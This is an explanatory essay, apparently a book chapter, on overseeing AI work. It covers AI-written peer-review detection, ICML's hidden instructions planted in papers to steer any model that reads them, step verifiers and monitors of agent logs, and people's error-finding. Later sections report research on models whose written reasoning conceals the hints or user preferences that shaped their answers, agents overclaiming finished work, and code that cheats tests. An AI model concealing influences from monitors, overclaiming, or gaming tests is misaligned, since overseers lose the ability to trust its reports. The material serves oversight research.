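Reviewers and annotators can now hand in a judgement that a language model wrote. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed answers written by a model. Most of the 44 removed these answers from their data, but six kept them without any special treatment. The other 56 may have received no such answers, or may have failed to recognise them.

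Scientific conferences have the same problem with peer reviews, and many allow reviewers to use a language model only to polish text they wrote themselves. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection software can enforce such a rule. They took reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without modern AI, and had language models polish some of them and write new reviews of the same papers. The two best detectors were the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero.

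| Type of review | Pangram calls it AI-written | GPTZero calls it AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written entirely by a person | 0% | 1% |

Even a 3% error rate on polished reviews could lead to many false accusations, because such reviews are probably common. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews: 500 written by AI, 4,000 written by people and polished with AI, and 5,500 written by people alone. Pangram would flag about 492 of the AI-written reviews and 124 of the polished ones, so about one accusation in five would be false. Saha and colleagues add that the detectors may have trained on some of the same human reviews, so their real error rates could be higher.

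These errors make it hard to know how widespread the practice is. Pangram claimed that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its new detector with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 papers from that conference. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-written and the new one only 5%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The new detector classified many more as human reviews refined by AI.

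Authors' complaints provide some independent evidence about Pangram's accuracy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which authors accused an ICLR 2026 reviewer of using AI, and Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-written. Authors often pointed to concrete signs such as invented citations. This suggests that Pangram catches blatant cases. But authors probably complain mostly about these, so the complaints don't show how well Pangram handles the rest.

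### Hidden instructions in the papers

In 2026, ICML used a different method that works much like a planted error. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper and copied the model's answer would then submit a review containing both phrases.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explain why this method can produce far fewer false accusations than a detector that judges writing style. The organisers choose each phrase at random, so a reviewer's style has no effect on the choice. One version of the method asks the model to open its review with an invented citation, chosen from 109,989 combinations of surname and year. Suppose people wrote 10,000 reviews without AI, and 11 of them opened with a citation on that list. The chance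 that even one matches the citation chosen for its paper is at most 11/109,989, or about 1 in 10,000. In experiments with the best-performing setup, the models included the invented citation in 98.6% of reviews. When another model paraphrased reviews containing the hidden signals, more than 94% of the reviews kept them.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML's organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all. The organisers drew two phrases per paper from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every match. They found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 reviewers. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers. The organisers estimated the chance of falsely flagging even one review at 0.0001.

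They also say that the check was easy to evade and probably caught only careless copying. Reviewers could have read about it online for almost the whole review period. The penalty was large compared with the time saved, since a paper may take months to write and copying a review saves only hours, yet hundreds of reviewers still did it. The penalty may not have deterred some of them because they didn't know about the check and didn't expect to be caught.

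A match proves that the reviewer used a language model, but not that they never read the paper, and Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging the quality of the reviews. AI-written reviews can be useful when everyone knows what they are. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred labelled AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Undeclared use is a problem even if the review is good, because an editor who thinks she has three independent opinions may have three answers from the same model.

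### Gaming, trust and cost

People can learn to recognise planted tests. Workers flag gold questions that come up repeatedly, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research on annotators who work together to identify them. An overseer can use a larger pool of tests, replace them often and remove clues such as file size. She can also compare scores on old and new tests, since a reviewer who does well only on the old ones has probably learned to recognise them.

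Another objection is that secret tests damage trust. A reviewer may resent hidden instructions in a paper, especially if they could lose their own work over a false accusation. Agarwal and colleagues reply that conferences also depend on people following rules they agreed to. The manager can avoid some of the resentment by telling the engineer that she plants defects, but not where. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists, and detection probably still improved.

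Realistic planted errors take a lot of work to make. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an easier approach, in which a program generates gold questions from data that people have already labelled correctly. Generating errors this way is harder for the payments service, because a planted defect has to look like an honest mistake and fit the surrounding code. Somebody also has to remove the defect before the release, so the manager should plant defects only in a separate copy of the code.

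Planted errors also take up time that reviewers could spend on real work. Chen and Howe compared planting targets with double screening, the system used for mammograms in the Australian state of Victoria, while keeping the workload equal. In one condition, two people searched each image for a target that appeared in 4% of images. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent searching images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. Reviewers checked the reported targets in both conditions. Planting targets seemed to increase both correct detections and false alarms, but it did not convincingly improve searchers' ability to tell targets from harmless marks. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying the method in a clinic.

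## The cost of reading long reasoning, and how well people do it

A random sample of files can show whether an engineer did the reading. It works much less well on a long argument, where one wrong step can ruin the conclusion and a sample will probably miss that step. Suppose an AI adviser supports its verdict on the payments service with a chain of 500 steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

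1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At two minutes a step, the manager needs almost 17 hours to read the chain.

She could run an automatic checker instead. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it will raise about five false alarms on a flawless chain, and fewer than one flawless chain in 100 will have none. But it can still save her time if she checks only the steps it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong steps. It will flag five or six steps per chain, which she can check in 11 minutes. About one in twelve of the flagged steps will actually be wrong. If she always decides correctly, the chance that an error remains falls from 39% to 5%.

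False alarms are a bigger problem in training, because nobody can look at every flag. A developer who rejected every chain with a flagged step would discard 99% of the flawless ones. Keeping 95% of them would require a checker with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per step.

These figures are probably optimistic. The errors the checker misses are likely to be subtle ones that a person would miss too. Reading the written reasoning also helps only as far as it reflects what produced the verdict.

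### Checking steps instead of answers

The easiest way to grade an AI system's solution to a maths problem is to check its final answer against the answer key, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human marks on individual steps of a model's solutions and trained a reward model on them. This reward model picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers.

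Models now write much longer chains of reasoning, full of false starts, which makes each step slow for people to mark and hard for automatic checkers to judge. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) shorten the chain before checking it. One model rewrites it as a short numbered solution, without the dead ends, repeated calculations and abandoned assumptions. A second model, the verifier, gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none, along with an explanation. It looks for the first error because the later steps build on it.

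Wu and colleagues trained the verifier on more than 40,000 expert annotations. To save the experts' time, they ran the current verifier several times on each solution and mostly sent the experts those on which its answers varied. For example, if it located the error at step 6 in three of eight runs, at step 9 in three, and found no error in two, no answer would have come up in more than three runs, so the solution would be worth sending to an expert.

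The training reward is also lower for a wrong verdict than for naming the wrong step. The verifier gets −1 if it approves a faulty solution or rejects a correct one. If it correctly detects an error but names a step d places away from the true one, it gets λ^d, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, it gets 0.25 for missing by two steps.

On a test set of about 2,200 solutions, using a vote across eight runs for each, the verifier correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 83.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the much larger model Qwen3-Max-Preview. The verifier's accuracy fell to 71.9% when it had to name the exact step. Wu and colleagues also ran it on a widely used collection of AI-written solutions whose makers had checked only the final answers. They estimated that 7.0% of these solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

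Naming the step matters because a reviewer can reject something for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions in medicine, maths, science, coding and an artificial language called Lojban, with expert notes on where the errors are. Some of the coding examples are arguments that give the right verdict on a program but don't identify its actual errors. A test that scores only the verdict would give such an argument full marks. A manager who relied on one would be right to hold back the release, but would then send her team to fix code that already worked. Most research on oversight still scores only verdicts, partly because getting experts to locate errors is expensive.

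Shortening the chain suits maths problems, where the question is whether a valid argument leads to the answer. It suits investigations less well. If the adviser started a permission test, got an error message and moved on, a rewrite could omit this as a dead end, although the manager would want to know about it. The rewriting model might also correct a wrong step, and the verifier would then approve reasoning the adviser never did.

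### Whether verdicts survive a shorter record

Logs of an agent's actions are also long, and reviewers often see only a condensed version. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how this affects AI verifiers. They took recorded runs from four collections of agent tasks and had seven models judge each run, first from the full log and then from a version with part of the evidence hidden. The correct verdict was the same for both versions. They then counted how many verdicts that were correct with the full log became wrong or unusable when evidence was hidden.

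| What the verifier saw in place of the full log | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several operations merged into one larger action | 31.0% |
| A helper agent's result, without the work behind it | 30.9% |
| A marker in place of the earlier history | 20.3% |

The verifiers' method affected the kind of errors they made. When operations were merged, verifiers that judged the log directly lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, and nearly all of these became wrong verdicts. Verifiers that first had to identify their evidence lost 34.5%, but in about 70% of those cases they gave no usable verdict, and fewer of their correct verdicts became wrong (10.6%, compared with 15.8%). An overseer who can open the full log may well prefer the second kind, because she can use the missing verdicts to decide where to look.

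Restoring the hidden entries recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same partial log recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the loss came from verifiers giving inconsistent answers rather than missing evidence. Restoring only the order and names of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, compared with 74% to 83% for the exact entries, so a list of the tools an agent used is a poor substitute for what the tools returned.

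The study is limited because all its verifiers were models and none of its condensed logs was a prose summary, which could preserve more evidence or mislead the reader. Many of the verdicts were also poor even when the verifiers had the full log. On one collection of safety tasks, most of them scored between 51% and 66%, on a measure where guessing would score about 50%.

### Showing only the decisions that matter

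Most steps in a long job are routine, so a reviewer might need to see only the few choices that affect the result. For instance, an agent analysing survey data might drop every incomplete response, which changes the group of people the results describe. That may be reasonable, but the person who asked for the analysis would probably want to know.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether a model can pick out such choices in software projects. Here the model acts as a monitor, which reads what the agent did and tells the user what to check. The benchmark has three parts:

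- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to notice which behaviours of the code the description no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they change five behaviours in a project's code so that it no longer does what the description says, although all the existing tests still pass. One such change might replace a rule that answers must match exactly with a looser rule that they must mean roughly the same.
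- In FeedbackTrace, they use 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. The monitor sees the session up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision behind the objection.

Sun and colleagues built a program that groups scattered evidence by activity and links each group to its sources. Giving the monitors this organised version improved their scores in most settings. Even with that help, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures on the real sessions.

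A monitor that misses decisions can be worse than it sounds, because the reviewer doesn't see what it left out. Suppose a chain of 500 steps contains five important decisions, and the monitor has a 50% chance of showing her each one. She'll finish reading in about five minutes on average, but have only a 3% chance of seeing all five. FeedbackTrace may also understate the difficulty, because its targets come from decisions that users objected to. It can't test whether a monitor would find the ones users never noticed.

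### Letting a machine check a proof

If the adviser can write its argument as a formal proof, a proof assistant such as Lean can check all 500 steps without raising false alarms. However long the proof is, and whether or not its author is honest, the reviewer only has to read the statement that was proved and the definitions it uses. If these take up 30 lines and she spends two minutes on each, she'll finish in an hour.

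She needs to read those lines carefully. Suppose the adviser proves that whenever the payments service accepts a request, the sender has permission for the request's account. If "the request's account" is defined as the first account listed, the proof is valid but the hole in the batch endpoint is still there. The adviser should have proved that the sender has permission for every account in the request. Someone who wasn't thinking about batches could easily approve the original statement.

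The reviewer can test a statement by checking whether it holds for a version of the code with a known hole. If it does, the statement is too weak. She can also have the proof assistant list everything the proof assumes, then check that all the assumptions can be true together, since anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

Most advice doesn't come in this form. An adviser can state and prove a rule about permissions, but whether something is safe to release also depends on how staff handle passwords and what new methods thieves come up with next year.

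### How well people find errors in an agent's work

All of these shortcuts still leave something for a person to read, so it matters how well people read it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

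In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a restaurant order, although the shopping cart held only two.

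The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of this difference. Still, the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

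For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked every requirement and assumption to the matching place in the log. Each participant judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
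| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

*The counts follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.*

People caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the old one. Its small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but with only twelve participants this could be chance. They also felt more confident when they had missed an error, though the evidence for that is only slightly stronger.

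The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. An overclaim would look the same in a real product that summarises an agent's log. Many participants also opened a browser and did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

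A checklist also doesn't help an overseer notice work the agent didn't do. One participant said they could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have. An overseer has to measure that coverage from the record.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Those participants may have needed more time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. They paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, with two possible answers per question. Before researching a question, participants gave their own estimate and then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4. The researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the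 questions.

Participants were right 74% of the time after about 16 hours of research per person. A second group, which also got a GPT-4-written list of points to research, was right 73% of the time. Accepting every answer from the AI without any research would have scored 75%. The study paid at least $17.50 per question.

The research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has just read a confident explanation may search for its claims, find that several are true, and overlook a false one.

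Participants with an accuracy of 74% may still have caught some of the AI's errors. Of its 48 answers, 36 were right and 12 wrong. A person who caught four of the wrong ones and rejected four or five of the right ones would score about 74%. For some decisions, that would be better than accepting every answer. If approving a faulty release is fifty times as bad for the manager as delaying a sound one, she would accept four or five false alarms to catch four faulty releases.

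In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about similar problems for about seven minutes each. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. People who first read the AI's arguments for both answers did no better overall, but did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

These results seem to conflict with those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with a chatbot than either the participants or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This works well while people can answer questions that the model can't, but it involves no real checking, and its advantage shrinks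 as models improve.

The published version of the study, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), limits its conclusions to the simple methods it tested. Most participants were not specialists, and both AI models are now old. A security engineer reading an argument about permissions knows the subject much better than a freelancer looking up Lojban grammar does. But newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so it isn't clear whether reviewing their answers has become easier or harder.

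### Dividing the work between people and AI

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together usually helped when the person was better than the AI, but the person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

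One way around this is to have people and AI judge different cases. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this for checking factual claims. They used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating when it wasn't, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either the AI's or the people's alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose there are 1,000 claims. The AI is confident about 800 of them and right on 95% of those, but it is right on only 65% of the other 200. People are right on 80% of any claims they check.

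| Who checks | Correct ratings out of 1,000 | Claims that people read |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 890 | 0 |
| People alone | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere | 920 | 200 |

The method depends on the AI being right more often when it is confident. In this example, the AI was confident when it made 40 of the remaining 80 errors, and nobody reviews those. Checking a random sample of the confident ratings would at least show how common such errors are.

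Jain and colleagues also gave people an AI assistant to help them check claims. It improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at deciding when to trust it if they saw only the evidence it had found. This fits the confirmation-bias experiments, where everyone read the AI's answer before starting their research. An overseer could therefore show reviewers the relevant log entries first and the adviser's conclusion afterwards.

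### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Paid volunteers in a short study may behave differently from people who review work every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI tools. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

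The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share people approved without a comment stayed at about half, so each reviewer was approving roughly twice as many pull requests this way.

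These percentages understate the change, because the total was growing. Applied to a company that used to handle 100 pull requests a month, they work out roughly like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes were merged without human review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

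A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it, since good code may need no comment. There was also no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise when developers started using AI, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems.

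When people did review AI-written changes, they didn't seem to rush. These changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. The company kept up by letting many changes skip human review. This is only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools. But its target counted accepted changes, so it didn't reflect the shift away from human review, and other companies with similar targets could easily miss such a shift too.

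### When full reading is worth its price

For a single decision, reading everything pays if

chance of an error × chance that the reader finds it × loss avoided > cost of reading

Suppose any wrong step in the 500-step chain would make the verdict wrong, and the reader's time costs $100 an hour. Reading the chain would cost about $1,670. In the last of the trace studies, people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%. If the manager's reader does as well, the chance that the chain contains an error and the reader finds it is 39% × 54%, or about 21%. Reading the whole chain is therefore worth the money if a bad release would cost more than about $7,800.

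A breach of a payments service could cost far more than that, but the manager should also compare full reading with the cheaper options. After the automatic checker and 11 minutes of looking at flagged steps, the chance of a remaining error is only 5%. Reading the whole chain after that is worthwhile only if a bad release would cost more than about $63,000. The true threshold is probably higher, because the remaining errors will be harder to find. This estimate assumes that the checker catches 90% of wrong steps, which somebody has to test. The same problem arises with AI critics.

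Reading is more useful when the reader knows something the adviser doesn't. The manager may know that customers send batches with accounts from several companies, and so might notice a step in the argument that would otherwise look harmless. If she knows less than the adviser about every part of the argument, the experiments with online research suggest that 17 hours of reading could leave her more confident but no more accurate. In that case, she'd do better to pay a specialist to read the 30 steps on permissions.

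A developer who needs training rewards can't pay for 17 hours of reading per chain, but can spread the cost of expert reading over many chains by training a verifier. Wu and colleagues' experts annotated about 40,000 shortened solutions, and the verifier trained on their annotations can check any number of new solutions. Experts will still need to read some of the new solutions in full from time to time, because the verifier may miss kinds of mistakes that weren't in its training data.

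## Whether written reasoning shows how the conclusion was reached

A trained verifier can tell the manager whether an argument holds up, but not whether the adviser used it to reach its verdict. An AI adviser might write two sound pages about the permission rules but approve the release because her message said she hoped to ship on Friday. People often treat written reasoning like this as an explanation anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI presented the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model.

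### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

An overseer can learn what she needs to know even from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose an AI adviser skips a folder because long reviews scored badly in its training, but writes, "These look like old tests, so I'll skip them." That isn't the real reason, but the overseer still learns which folder the adviser didn't read.

Written reasoning can also reflect how a model reached its conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to look for security holes in code. Inside one model, they found a pattern of activity that accompanied the written step of identifying a hole. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. The result is borderline, and they don't claim it proves the text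 faithful, but it suggests that the step described in the text had some effect on the answer.

A jury of three other AI models then graded the analyses. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but chose the right one of three grades only 42% of the time. Grading everything "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the model wrongly claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, although the mistake was visible in the written reasoning.

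In a second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, while seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact cause. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success provides little evidence about the value of the reasoning.

### Checks that exist only in the text

The manager can use the record to find out whether the adviser falsely claimed to have opened a file. But rechecking a file that is already open leaves no trace in the record, so her only evidence of it may be the adviser's own statement, such as "I went through the permission checks again and they are all correct."

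The manager can still ask for text she can follow, instead of just "All correct." If the adviser lists each account in a sample batch next to the line of code that checks it, the missing check for the second account should stand out.

The adviser may also have settled on its answer before writing most of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes two studies of this. Boppana and colleagues read models' internal activity and found that the models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing. Ye and colleagues found that reasoning has less influence on the answer after about the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning text.

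A justification written after the conclusion can still be valid. If the adviser guesses that there is a flaw and then finds the faulty line, the manager can check the line herself, so it doesn't matter which came first. The order matters much more when the verdict is "approve", because she is then relying on the text as evidence that the adviser searched for defects. A model that decided to approve in its first paragraph may have spent the rest looking for support.

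### Inserting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young gave 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

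| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 | 1,236 |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases (87.8%), and the final answer did so in 3,450 (32.8%). An overseer who read only the answers would have missed the hint in 5,820 cases where the reasoning mentioned it. In another 1,236 cases (11.8%), neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. The gap between reasoning and answers was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning mentioned the hint in 93% of cases, while none of its 819 answers did.

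These figures are rough because a word search misses paraphrases and counts words such as "consistent" and "source" even when they have nothing to do with the hint. Written reasoning can also mention a hint without stating that the model used it.

The test also ignores cases in which the model keeps its original answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025), models kept their correct answer 67% to 76% of the time, and many failed to mention the misleading cue even then. The manager would probably want to know that somebody had left a misleading note in the code, even if it didn't fool the adviser.

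### Cutting or changing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and rewording it.

Suppose the adviser writes ten paragraphs of reasoning and approves the release. A tester deletes the last eight, has the adviser answer immediately, and repeats this 100 times. If the adviser still approves 98 times, the deleted paragraphs had almost no effect on the verdict. The tester could instead change "the loop checks every account" to "the loop checks only the first account". An adviser that relied on that sentence should now reject the release.

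If a paraphrase of the reasoning keeps its apparent meaning but the model does worse, the exact wording was helping the model in a way that an ordinary reader couldn't see. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend using several tests together because no single one detects every way in which reasoning can be unfaithful. Hints are good at revealing justifications written after the fact, while cuts and inserted mistakes are better for detecting text that helps the model calculate without describing the calculation.

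If a question is easy, the model can answer it without any written reasoning, so getting the same answer after deleting the reasoning may not indicate a problem. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examines Lanham and colleagues' measure, points to this difficulty.

### Asking a reader to predict behaviour

To measure monitorability, researchers give the reasoning to a reader, usually another AI model, and ask it a question they already know the answer to. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, introduced a set of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the set and describes three kinds of question: whether a hint or other planted change influenced the model's answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, and whether its output has some property, such as containing code that cheats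 its tests.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the reader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake:

g-mean² = true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose a hint influenced 50 of 200 reviews. A reader who flags 40 of those 50 and 30 of the other 150 judges 80% of each group correctly, so the score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A reader who never flags anything judges 75% of all the reviews correctly but scores zero. Tossing a coin for each review scores about 0.25.

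Researchers can run the test with the reasoning alone, with the actions and outputs alone, and with all three. Comparing the results shows how much the reasoning adds to what an overseer could already see. According to OpenAI, Guan and colleagues found that readers who could see the reasoning did much better than those who saw only actions, and that readers generally did better when models wrote longer reasoning.

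### From planted hints to preferences found in email

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes early experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature influenced the answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention it.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models trained to reason before answering. Young reports that these models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. Both experiments used artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary prompts, at a fairly low rate.

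An AI adviser is more likely to pick up a bias from the material it reads than from a professor's hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested this in 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a user asked about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the model could see signs of the user's politics. These signs appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

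They counted how often the answer followed the user's preference, and how often the reasoning in those cases included a stated decision to tailor the answer. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those come with such a statement, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%, of all answers follow the preference without such a statement.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The share of silently tailored answers was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. This is a problem for the manager because an agent reviewing her code gets nearly everything through tools. If it finds a chat message in which she says she wants to ship this week, its reasoning is less likely to mention the message's influence than if she had said so in her request.

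Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. They measured how often it rated a random tailored answer as more suspicious than a random untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. Without it, it scored at most 0.02 lower, and for preferences found through tools the difference could have been due to chance. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the reasoning in every condition.

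Asking models to name the source of everything they used didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

### When the measures disagree

The result of a hint test depends heavily on who or what decides whether a model acknowledged the hint. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A word search found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three AI judges for cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint was actually a reason for the answer, counted 69.7% of cases as acknowledgments. In Young's other paper, a word search using different word lists on nearly the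 same cases found acknowledgments in 87.8%.

The gap was largest for hints about a professor's opinion. The search and panel found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. A model that writes "The professor says A, but let me work it out" has mentioned the hint, but judges could reasonably disagree about whether it has admitted using it. The choice of method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh.

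Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, though he used different prompts and a different version of the model. An overseer choosing an adviser should therefore not compare faithfulness scores from different studies. Comparisons within one study are safer. When Gema and colleagues used a second judge, it rated every model's reasoning as more open, but the scores were still lower for tool results than for user messages.

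Measures that look inside the model also have problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that one of its measures depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, so the score could change even if the model relied on its reasoning as much as before.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that developers shouldn't take everything in a model's reasoning at face value, but argues that they can often do without complete faithfulness. They need enough information to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that the reasoning may provide it. METR proposes treating the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, rather than as a story about how it thought.

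On this view, results from hint tests may not apply to harder work. Following a professor's hint requires no intermediate steps, so a model can easily do it without writing anything down. Tracing a permission through twelve files produces many intermediate results, and a model that has to write these down leaves a record of them. The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing, and it weakens as models learn to do more without it.

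### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can spoil it

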